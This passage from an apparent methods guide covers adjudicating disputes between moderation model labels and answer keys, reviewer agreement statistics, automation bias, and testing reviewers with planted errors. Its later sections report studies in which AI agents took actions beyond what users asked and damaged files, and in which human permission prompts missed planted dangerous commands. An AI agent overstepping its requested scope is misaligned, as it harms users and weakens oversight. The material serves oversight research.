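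A screen that offers only "key right" and "model right" leaves out the last three verdicts. Suppose that 40 of the 400 conflicts in the 10,000-decision example depend on an undefined word in the policy, that 20 lack context, and that the model is wrong in 119 of the other 340. The reviewer has to choose one of the two verdicts for the 60 doubtful items as well. The model's error count among the conflicts is then 119 if they are all marked "model right" and 179 if they are all marked "key right". The policy's owner also never hears about the undefined word, which will cause the same conflicts next month.

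With all five verdicts, the team can report the range from 119 to 179, or leave out the 60 items and say how many it left out. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares models that grade answers, people rechecked the disputed labels and could mark an item as indecisive. The corrected accuracy figures use the person's label in place of the original only where the person reached a decision.

### One post from conflict to verdict

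The invented pool post from earlier reads, "Jay held his breath for 94 seconds at the pool. Who can beat that?" The key has "allowed" and the model gives "violation". Suppose the relevant clause bans posts that invite others to try a challenge with a real risk of serious injury, but exempts warnings and news reports.

1. Reviewer A judges the post blind and writes: "Violation. It invites others to try, and a breath-holding contest in a pool can end in drowning." A marks the confidence as low.
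2. Because of the low confidence, reviewer B also judges the post blind, and writes: "Allowed. The post doesn't say that Jay was underwater, and holding your breath on a pool chair is harmless."
3. The two reasons differ over a fact, so the team opens the thread. In a reply, the author of the post says that Jay never came up for air.
4. B still thinks of this as an ordinary children's game. An expert in water safety confirms that swimmers who compete at holding their breath can lose consciousness without warning.

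The team can now record the verdict "key wrong", with this reason: "The post violates the clause. 'Who can beat that?' invites readers to try, and the author's reply shows that Jay was underwater. Such contests can cause blackout and drowning, so they carry a real risk of serious injury. The post is neither a warning nor a news report, and the clause has no exception for common games."

This reason includes the part of the clause that decides the case, the evidence, and an answer to the best argument for the other label, so someone who disagrees can see which step to dispute.

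If the clause exempted "ordinary games" without defining them, both reviewers would have a defensible reading, and the verdict would be "policy unclear". If the owner then ruled that underwater contests are not ordinary games, the post would get the label "violation" under the new version of the policy, but the old label would not count as an error in the key.

### How often each side is right

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives a rare count of verdicts for permission decisions. The study used 600 invented tasks for AI agents at a fictional software company. A language model decided which of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, each task needed. One expert relabelled a random 60 tasks without seeing the model's answers, which gave 688 yes-or-no decisions to compare. The expert then reviewed the conflicts with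 the model's justifications visible. The model had also rated the sensitivity of each task's data as low, medium or high, and the expert checked those ratings too.

| Question | Conflicts | Person right | Model right | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task need this permission? | 20 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| How sensitive is the data? | 24 | 17 | 6 | 1 |

Noyan describes the 20 permission conflicts as 20 of the 60 records. But the reported 97.1 percent agreement over 688 decisions also works out to 20 disagreements, so the conflicts are probably individual decisions, spread over about 19 records.

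The same model did slightly better than the same person on permissions but much worse on sensitivity. A team therefore shouldn't presume that either side is right, or assume that the result on one question will hold for another.

Assuming that the person was right would have made the model look much more dangerous than it was. Noyan's error rates imply that the model seemed at first to have granted about seven permissions that the tasks did not need, but that only about one of these still counted as a model error after the review.

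These counts are small. The person was wrong in 10 of the 18 permission conflicts that had a clear answer, a share with a 95 percent interval of 31 to 78 percent. The verdicts may also have favoured the person, because the expert was judging their own earlier labels, or the model, because the expert read its justifications. Noyan published the log of decisions so that others can check them.

A reviewer's strictness or leniency can also decide which side wins. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people settled conflicts over whether summaries contained claims that their sources did not support. They chose the stricter label in 83 percent of conflicts from one dataset and 73 percent from the other, and tended to choose it at any sign of inconsistency. In the 10,000-decision example, the model blocked the item in 300 of the 400 conflicts, so a strict reviewer would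 favour the model overall and a lenient one would favour the key. Counting the verdicts separately for items the model blocked and items it allowed makes this tendency easier to spot.

### Cohen's kappa

A team should find out how often two reviewers reach the same verdict. The percentage of items on which they agree can mislead, because two people who call almost everything "allowed" will agree most of the time without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure from 1960, corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

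κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Suppose reviewers A and B both label 100 posts:

| | B: violation | B: allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 5 | 4 |
| A: allowed | 6 | 85 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 90 of 100 posts, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.90. A calls 9 percent of the posts violations and B calls 11 percent violations, so by chance they would agree on 0.09 × 0.11 + 0.91 × 0.89, or 0.8198. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8198) / (1 − 0.8198), or about 0.45. This low value is appropriate because both reviewers flagged only 5 of the 15 posts that either one flagged.

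If they instead agreed on 45 violations and 45 allowed posts, and each flagged 5 that the other allowed, they would still agree on 90 percent of the posts, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is. A team should calculate it separately for conflicts and spot checks, since violations are probably much rarer in the spot checks.

In Noyan's study, the person and the model agreed on 97.1 percent of permission decisions, with a kappa of 0.917. In the study by He and colleagues, two annotators chose among four actions in 27,819 cases and agreed on 85.5 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.755. Under one common convention, a kappa above 0.8 counts as "almost perfect" agreement.

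A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, since two people who misread a clause in the same way agree perfectly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that scoring a model against people likewise measures agreement with the annotator, not correctness. Kappa should also be calculated from independent judgements. Noyan reports that it rose from 0.917 to 0.967 after the review, but by then the expert had changed some labels after reading the model's justifications, so the earlier value is the better measure of agreement.

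### Second reviewers and escalation

If a single reviewer judges 90 percent of conflicts correctly, 40 of 400 verdicts will be wrong. Having two such reviewers judge every conflict, with a third deciding when they differ, reduces that to about 11 but requires 872 readings instead of 400. This assumes two possible answers and independent mistakes. The gain will be smaller if reviewers tend to misread the same clauses.

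A team that can't give every conflict a second reading can reserve this for conflicts where the reviewer is unsure, a mistake could do serious harm, or the verdict is one of the last three in the list. It should add a random tenth of the remaining conflicts to estimate kappa. Rechecking only the verdicts that change the key favours the key, because mistakes in its favour are never rechecked. The exception is the spot checks, where rechecking only those verdicts makes sense because a few false alarms can double the resulting estimate.

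When two reviewers still disagree, someone with more knowledge or authority has to decide. An expert can say what a chemical does or how a clause normally applies, but only the policy's owner can decide what an undefined word should mean. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE* that large platforms mostly do not let frontline reviewers use discretion, and that their policies often state when to escalate. Platforms can examine only a tiny fraction of decisions carefully because doing so is slow.

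In He et al.'s procedure, two annotators labelled each item, and a model's separate assessment flagged further disagreements. For each disputed item, a lead adjudicator and another model proposed resolutions. Three annotators who had not worked on the item then voted on the proposals without knowing who had made them. Voting blind keeps the annotators from deferring to the lead adjudicator or the model, but the procedure takes up to six people per item.

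*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese test set for safety judgements, relies more on models. Three models labelled each answer, and a fourth reviewed two-to-one splits. Safety experts inspected 40 percent of the split cases blind, discussed the unresolved ones using the relevant policy, and recorded a final label and a confidence level. Models alone decided the other 60 percent of the splits, so those labels deserve less trust.

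A smaller team could use a shorter path:

1. Two reviewers judge the item blind and write their reasons.
2. If they differ, an expert reads the item and both reasons, without the reviewers' names and without knowing which label came from the model.
3. The expert gives a verdict and cites the clause that supports it. If no clause settles the matter, the item goes to the policy's owner.
4. The owner makes a ruling and adds it to the policy, and the team checks other items that the ruling affects.

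### Mistakes, vague policies and differing values

Reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the policy is vague, or because they hold different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) matches each cause with a remedy. The signs in the table are rules of thumb for telling the causes apart.

| Source | Likely sign | Remedy |
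|---|---|---|
| Mistake in doing the task | The reviewer withdraws the label after rereading the clause | Training and quality control |
| Vague policy | Reviewers cite different clauses, or read the same word differently | Clearer policy wording |
| Differing values | Reviewers agree on the facts and the wording, but not on what counts as harm | Deliberation about whose views the policy should reflect |

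The sources overlap, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because defining a vague word often means choosing between values.

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings with those of 112 people, who had each rated the same 350 conversations between users and an early Google chatbot. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the average than most individual raters' were, but it rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given a harmless reply to someone who wanted advice. GPT-4 was stricter than most people on another 21 conversations, usually because the chatbot had made a biased remark that people found harmless or had failed to condemn one by the user. Movva and colleagues saw these disagreements as differences in values, though they noted that different instructions might change the ratings.

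Later research on the same conversations suggests that values are only part of the explanation. Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rules to each rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's replies. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and the policy was unclear about whether that was enough. GPT-4's strictness about biased remarks in the 2024 study raises much the same question, which a policy's owner could answer in one sentence.

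Some disagreement remains even when the wording is clear. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the majority had called safe. A majority vote discards these views. But demographics are only a rough guide to them, because Movva and colleagues found about as much variation in agreement with GPT-4 within groups as across all raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites studies in which moral values or individual rating habits predicted safety labels better than demographics did, but notes that such values and habits are costly to measure.

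How a team should handle reviewers' differing values depends on what the labels are for. If the team wants to know whether a post breaks the company's policy, the policy's owner has to choose one answer, and reviewers should apply it even if they dislike it. If it wants to know what users find harmful, the split between reviewers is the result, so the team should keep all the votes.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to detect conflicts of values automatically. They instructed five copies of one small model to emphasise different concerns, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and ran them on 1,000 social media posts. Each copy decided whether to keep each post and explained why. If the explanations were similar but the decisions differed, Wawer and Chudziak suspected a conflict of values. If both differed, they suspected missing context, ambiguity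 or noise.

This classification had a correlation of 0.41 with disagreement among human annotators, a modest improvement over 0.34 for a measure of how evenly the five votes split. The result shows only that people tended to disagree about these posts, not that they disagreed about values. A team could use the method to choose items for a second reviewer, but not to decide what kind of disagreement each item involves.

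Low agreement between people is a simpler sign that a boundary is unclear. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models abandon their position when a user attacks it. Its automated judge agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.405 to 0.469, but two people agreed with each other at only 0.395 on the same items. Most of the disagreement concerned partial surrender, which suggests a vague category rather than an especially bad judge. With only 30 items, a kappa near 0.4 is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction.

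A team can also look for vague wording before people start to disagree. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a model paraphrase a policy and an automated system label the same posts under both versions. People read only the posts whose labels differed, then clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched closely. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts label the cases on which several models differ and write explanations, which a model uses to revise the labelling guide.

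### Should people define and models label?

Berlin and Swanda propose that people should define each category and a model should assign the labels. Each category has a document they call a constitution. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long and lists required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. Several models use it to label conversations, and software traces the models' disagreements to particular passages and drafts changes. A person accepts, edits or rejects each change.

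Their main argument is that people cannot keep such a long document in mind. They gave the full constitutions to people and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counted how often three people or three models failed to agree unanimously on the user's intent in 392 test conversations:

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
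| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda also read the 91 cases in which most people disagreed with most models. Annotators often marked a related category instead of the one in question, or reacted to alarming words without applying the definition. A model can also use a new version of the document immediately, while people need retraining.

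The long definitions also made the models agree with each other more often. GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent 22.9 times per 1,000 real chatbot conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and 0.4 times when given the long definition, called a constitution.

This is strong evidence of consistency but much weaker evidence of accuracy. Part of the improvement may come from the exclusions, because a definition that flags fewer conversations leaves less to disagree about, and one that flagged nothing would produce perfect agreement. Kappa would help correct for this, but the comparison uses raw disagreement rates.

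The largest gap between people and models was on non-violent crime, and it may also depend heavily on whether piracy counts. The people did not agree on about 118 of the 392 conversations, and Berlin and Swanda report 100 cases similar to the request for a free movie. Telling annotators that piracy counts, and asking about one category at a time, might close much of the gap.

Labels can be consistent and still miss much of what annotators call harassment. The first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and a model following it missed 65 percent of the conversations that annotators had called harassment. All four annotators agreed on 23 of the 26 missed conversations, many of which asked for invented and defamatory stories about named politicians. A model following a later version still missed 48 percent. Comparing models only with each other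 would not have revealed the remaining misses, whether the fault lies in the document or in the annotators' judgement.

People also still have to judge the hardest cases. Three leading models disagreed 191 times under the constitutions, and a partial check found that most of these cases were truly ambiguous. In one case, a user asked how to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own machines "for learning", but also wanted to make it undetectable. The models cited different passages of the same document, and a person had to decide how suspicious to be of the user to reach a verdict.

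The proposal is most useful for routine labels under a policy that already has detailed rulings. A team can test the proposal on its own policy by having people judge a few hundred random items blind and comparing their verdicts with the models' labels.

If a model's labels become the answer key for testing a similar model, the key and the tested model will share more errors. People should therefore continue to judge the conflicts and the spot checks, even if a model labels everything else.

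## Detecting reviewers who accept whatever is marked

A human verdict adds nothing if the reviewer only confirmed the answer already marked on the screen. Blind review prevents this by showing no marked answer. But a permission prompt has to show the action the agent wants to take, and a team may show suggested answers for routine facts to save time. In these reviews, the team needs to know how often each reviewer accepts a wrong marked answer (*undercorrection*) or rejects a right one (*overcorrection*).

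### Why people accept marked answers

Psychologists call the general tendency *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People may overlook signs of an error or believe the system judges better than they do.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several explanations in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person read ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the person judged whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, so they knew which were wrong, and based the errors on the kinds a language model had made on similar tables. The first three claims were either all right or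 all wrong. The results come from the other seven, four of which were wrong.

#### Saved effort

Annotators could accept a claim with one click. Half of them, chosen at random, had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a claim. They rejected fewer of the wrong claims than the other half, but also fewer of the right ones. They were slightly more accurate, at 68 percent against 66, but there was no difference in accuracy in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors.

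The extra work therefore made people more likely to accept an answer without making them less accurate overall. That is still a problem in a safety review if a missed violation does more harm than a false alarm. A team can even out the work by asking for a reason with every verdict, not only with rejections. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another supply the corrections.

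#### Anchoring

People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this on a subjective task with 410 annotators. The study mainly used 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people tagged each quotation with themes such as mistrust of vaccines, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups also saw tags suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4.

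Without seeing GPT-4's suggested tags, the annotators chose 40 percent of them. When they could see the suggestions, they chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on the layout, and the figure stayed in that range when they were told that the tags came from an AI. The number of quotations under the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

Some of this may be real help, since a suggestion can point out a theme that the annotator overlooked. But it also makes the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against the annotators' tags with F1, which penalizes both missed and surplus tags and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen the suggestions, although GPT-4's tags were the same.

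#### Trust in the system

A week before the emissions task, Beck and colleagues asked some of the annotators about their attitudes to AI. Those with favourable views let more errors through and were less accurate. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

These results don't show that a team should hire only sceptics. Four of the seven claims were wrong, so the experiment favoured people who rejected a lot, and the sceptics also rejected more of the right claims. Suppose a queue has 1,000 marked answers, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches an extra 20 percent of the wrong answers finds 10 more errors, but if they also reject an extra 5 percent of the right answers, they add about 48 false alarms.

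#### Rare errors

In the 10,000-decision example, 99 percent of the agreements are right, so a reviewer who accepts them all gets almost no sign that anything is wrong.

To test whether people catch rare errors among permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so most were recognizable as dangerous.

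The decline fits with attention fading while nothing goes wrong, but tiredness would produce the same decline, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. A company also ran this study on its own product and published the results when it made the classifier the default. The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

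Showing people a few errors at the start doesn't seem to keep them alert. In the emissions task, annotators who began with three wrong claims did no better afterwards than those who began with three right ones. But ten tables are too few to show what happens over a long shift.

Fewer prompts may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action approved 40 percent of these excessive ones. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about.

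That comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action no longer saw prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive participants. But the group with rules let more excessive actions through even when the actions its rules blocked are counted as caught.

#### Pay and poor prompts

Beck and colleagues offered half of the annotators in the emissions task a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no clear effect. It may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, or the annotators may already have been doing their best.

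Sometimes reviewers don't see enough to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader can't judge it from the prompt alone.

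It is uncertain how much each cause matters for permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not examined how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

### What the acceptance rate hides

The obvious way to look for rubber-stamping is to count how many marked answers each reviewer accepts. Suppose 95 percent of the marked answers are right. A careful reviewer accepts 99 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, and so accepts

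0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 94.6 percent

of all answers. A careless reviewer who accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers, and also 99 percent of the right ones, accepts 98.1 percent overall. In 400 items that is about 392 acceptances instead of 378, although the careless reviewer misses eight times as many errors.

| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Errors caught out of 40 |
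|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99% | 10% | 94.6% | 36 |
| Careless | 99% | 80% | 98.1% | 8 |
| Rejects at random | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 2 |

The last reviewer rejects about one item in 18 without reading any of them, and has the same acceptance rate as the careful reviewer. The acceptance rate also depends on how many of the marked answers in the queue are right. If 98 percent were right, the careful reviewer would accept 97.2 percent and look much more like the careless one.

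A real review shows how hard such rates are to interpret. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025, revised 2026), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues had a panel of language models label 943 sets of documents by the type of conflict among them, such as some documents being outdated. Two people from a pool of three then reviewed each set with the panel's label in view. Reviewers kept 84.9 percent of the labels in the first reviews and 94.9 percent in the second.

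The counts given by Mishra and colleagues imply that the first reviews changed 142 labels, the second changed 48, and only 19 labels were changed by both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7. The reviewers therefore mostly objected to different labels. The second reviews may have been careless, or the first may have been too critical, but without an independent answer nobody can say which objections were right.

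In another part of the same project, second reviewers saw a complete first review and could accept, edit or reject it. They accepted all 343 records in three queues and edited 127 of the remaining 457, or 28 percent. The acceptances alone don't show whether the first reviews in those three queues were unusually good or the second reviewers didn't examine them.

The 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts has the same problem. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents, which could mean that they read plans more carefully, or that plans need changing more often than commands do. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, the approval rates of a user who caught every dangerous command and a user who caught none would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

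### Planting errors in the queue

A better test is to queue *planted errors*, which are items whose marked answer the team knows is wrong. Out of 40, the careful reviewer in the example should catch about 36 and the careless one about 8. The exact 95 percent intervals for those catch rates are 76 to 97 percent and 9 to 36 percent, so the test easily separates the two.

Ten planted errors would usually be enough to tell these two reviewers apart, since one would catch about 9 and the other about 2. But ten are too few to separate a good reviewer from a mediocre one, because a reviewer who catches 9 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 56 to almost 100 percent. A single planted error per person, as in Anthropic's study, gives a rate for the group but almost no information about any one reviewer.

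The team also needs items whose marked answers it knows are right. Without them, a reviewer who rejected every marked answer would get a perfect score.

The procedure could be as follows:

1. Choose items with a settled answer, on which two people gave the same label in blind review and cited the same clause. Leave out items with the verdict "policy unclear" or "not enough information".
2. Mark each one with a wrong answer of a kind that the system really gives. The post about Jay holding his breath, once the team has settled it as a violation, could go to a new reviewer with "allowed" marked. If the screen normally shows an explanation, have a model write an equally fluent one for the wrong answer.
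3. Add a similar number of items with a right marked answer.
4. Spread both kinds at random through the whole queue, including the end of long sessions. Beck and colleagues recommend placing manipulated items throughout a task, and a test in the first ten minutes would miss a decline like the one among Anthropic's testers.
5. Tell reviewers that the queue contains tests, but not which items they are.
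6. Make sure that no planted answer takes effect. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. In a moderation queue, remove the planted items before anyone acts on the verdicts or saves them.
7. Have other reviewers judge the same items blind, to find out how many they get wrong when no answer is marked.
8. Count undercorrections and overcorrections separately, and decide beforehand what a poor score leads to. One option is a second, blind reading of everything the reviewer has judged since the last good score.

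If three people share the 400 conflicts and 300 spot checks, giving each of them 40 planted errors and 40 right answers adds 240 readings, or about a third. A team can spread out the extra work by planting a few items each week and combining the results over several months, although a reviewer's habits may change in that time.

#### Choosing the errors

The score depends heavily on which errors the team plants. In the emissions task, annotators caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented numbers, 77 percent of numbers from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent of errors that took an understanding of the rules to recognize. At those rates, the average annotator would catch about 33 of 40 misspelled or invented numbers but only 12 of 40 errors about the rules, and so could look careful or careless depending on the test.

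Most errors that matter in a safety review are probably about the rules, because the hard question is usually whether an exception applies. A high score on a test made of obvious slips would therefore show very little. Every reviewer should also get the same mix of errors so that the team can compare their scores.

Planted errors also have to be real errors. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve or reject each action allowed 21 percent of the assistant's attempts to post publicly about the user's trip and 88 percent of its calls to the airport to confirm the flight. Both actions went beyond the request, but many users would welcome the call, so approving it is weak evidence that a reviewer didn't read the prompt.

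#### What planted errors can't measure

If a team plants 40 errors in a set of 300 agreements that already contains 3 real ones, the share of wrong answers rises from 1 percent to almost 13 percent. Reviewers who keep finding errors may read more carefully than usual, so their scores may overstate how well they normally review. Planting one error per hundred items would raise the error rate less, but each reviewer would have to read about 4,000 items to see 40 planted errors.

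The planted items are also errors that somebody has already noticed, so they can't include mistakes that every reviewer makes, such as a clause that the whole team misreads.

For these reasons, the score is a poor basis for correcting other estimates. Suppose reviewers find 2 errors in 300 spot checks and catch 60 percent of the planted errors. Dividing 2 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 3.3 errors in the sample. The estimate would be 2.4 if the real errors were as easy to catch as the misspellings in the emissions task, and 6.5 if they were as hard to catch as the errors about the rules. Reviewers who do the spot checks without seeing the marked answer can't be influenced by it.

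### When accepting a wrong answer is an honest mistake

A reviewer who misses a planted error may have accepted whatever was marked, or may have examined the item and independently reached the same wrong answer. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, collected data that help distinguish these cases. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students check 50 knee X-rays for signs of osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier's help and once without. In the assisted session, students recorded their own answer to each X-ray before seeing the classifier's, and could then revise their own. The classifier was deliberately mediocre and matched the labels in the public X-ray collection on 35 of the 50 images.

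By those labels, students' final answers agreed with a wrong AI answer in 15.6 percent of their decisions, or about 398 of 2,550. Baltay and colleagues call this over-reliance. But students changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times after seeing the AI's. So in at least 85 percent of the 398 cases, the student had already chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. Hiding the AI's answer would not help these students, though training might.

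The high-school students had no medical training, so this share is probably larger than it would be among policy specialists. It is still the reason to have other people judge the planted items without seeing a marked answer. If they get 30 percent wrong, a reviewer who sees the marked answers and gets 35 percent wrong is probably not just accepting whatever is marked.

#### The key decides what counts as over-reliance

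Baltay and colleagues also had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the X-rays without seeing the existing labels. After discussing their differences, the three judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. The students' decisions are the same in every row of this table, and only the scoring changes:

| Images scored | Labels used | Agreed with a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Public collection | 15.6% |
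| 27 clear images | Public collection | 11.4% |
| 27 clear images | Panel | 7.8% |
| All 50 | Panel, with indeterminate counted as healthy | 13.9% |
| All 50 | Panel, with indeterminate counted as diseased | 20.9% |

The last two rows are calculated from the study's counts. Measured over-reliance ranges from 7.8 to 20.9 percent, and most of the range comes from the images the panel could not place.

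The panel's labels changed the scoring for only five of the 27 clear images. On three, the panel agreed with the AI rather than the collection, so 101 decisions to agree with the AI went from wrong to right. On the other two, 51 decisions went from right to wrong.

The panel's labels are not necessarily better than the collection's. Before their discussion, the three readers agreed only slightly on the five-point scale (kappa 0.18), and they tended to give higher grades than those in the collection. The study shows that the rate depends on which set of labels is used as the key, but it does not establish which set is correct.

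If a team plants errors by reversing labels from an unchecked key, some of those "errors" will be correct labels. In the 10,000-decision example, the key is wrong on 3.56 percent of items, so one or two of 40 reversed labels would be right, and careful reviewers would lose points for accepting them.

When an item has no settled answer, the team can still measure how much the marked answer sways reviewers. It shows the same unclear items to two random groups of reviewers, with "violation" marked for one group and "allowed" for the other. If 70 percent of the first group's verdicts are "violation" and 45 percent of the second group's are, the mark has moved the result by 25 percentage points, whichever label is right. Schroeder and colleagues made a similar comparison, but one of their groups saw no suggestions instead of the opposite label.

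### Review times and attention checks

Software can record how long each item stays on the screen, but a very short time is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it seems. In the emissions task, annotators averaged 54 seconds on wrong claims and 55 on right ones. They also averaged 55 seconds both when their own answer was right and when it was wrong.

Annotators' total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy. But when Beck and colleagues sorted annotators into four groups by total time and adjusted for other differences, the slower groups were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct claims. Annotators averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, so an annotator who speeds up may only have learned the task.

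Response time is an unreliable sign that a reviewer is accepting whatever is marked, because easy cases can be answered well quickly and slow reviewers can still follow the suggestion. In the X-ray study, students working without the AI gave 479 answers in under three seconds, mostly on easy images. Schroeder's annotators spent 54 seconds per quotation without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's tags on screen, yet they accepted most of the tags. They spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

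Review times are most useful for showing that someone can't have read an item. Nobody can read a 1,000-word conversation in four seconds, and a reviewer who never opened an agent's command log can't have checked it. A team can compare each time with the item's length and with other reviewers' times on the same item, then arrange a blind second reading of any item whose review time looks impossibly short. A normal time doesn't show that the reviewer thought about the answer.

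Ordinary attention checks have a similar weakness. They catch people who aren't reading, but someone can pass every easy question and still defer to the model on difficult items. Schroeder and colleagues gave each annotator two easy questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6 percent of these checks overall, and the rate did not change significantly when they had AI suggestions, so the checks did not detect the large shift towards GPT-4's tags.

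### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the law classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, but usually not ordinary content moderation or coding agents. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. The text calls this tendency automation bias and emphasizes systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.

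These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

This paragraph of the Act requires awareness but sets no limit on how many wrong answers a reviewer may accept. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that a duty to be aware is hard to enforce. It also criticizes the focus on providers, because the design of the review and the work setting also cause the bias. The organization that uses the system controls many of these causes, including quotas and shift length.

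Making reviewers aware of the bias may not change much by itself. Schroeder's annotators accepted suggestions about as often whether or not the screen said they came from an AI, although nobody had warned them about the bias. People are also poor judges of their own oversight. Schroeder's annotators felt more confident when they had suggestions, and Yan's participants reported about the same high level of control whether they had let through many excessive actions or few. Reviewers' results on planted errors would therefore be better evidence that an organization's oversight works than training records.

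## Saving verdicts as gold labels and using them again

A settled verdict can serve as a reference answer for years, but only if the team saves enough context with it. A later reader can't tell from the label alone which policy the reviewer applied, whether the reviewer had seen the model's answer, or how the item was chosen for review.

### What each record holds

This is an invented record for the post about Jay holding his breath:

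| Field | Entry | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Text of the post and its thread, copied at the time of review | The author may edit or delete the original |
| Policy version | Dangerous activities, version 7, clause 2 | The label is right only under this wording |
| Earlier key | "Allowed" | It shows which labels the review changed |
| Model version and answer | Moderator 3.1 with prompt 12: "violation" | Another version or prompt may answer differently |
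| What the reviewers saw | Post and policy, then the thread; neither existing label | It shows whether the verdict is independent of the model |
| Verdict and reason | Key wrong; the right label is "violation". The post invites readers to try an underwater contest that can cause drowning, and no exception applies | Others can check the reasoning and find verdicts that rest on the same clause |
| Reviewers | A: violation, low confidence. B: allowed. Water-safety expert consulted | If a reviewer turns out to be unreliable, the team can recheck that person's work |
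| Date | 14 September 2026 | It shows how old the label and the content are |
| Selection probability | 1, because the team reviewed every conflict | It determines how much the item counts in an estimate |
| Permitted use | Measurement only | It keeps the item out of prompts and training data |

The saved copy of the item must include everything the verdict depends on. Jay's post is a violation partly because a reply shows that he was underwater. If the team saved the post without its thread, a system that answered "allowed" would lose a point even though its input didn't include that reply.

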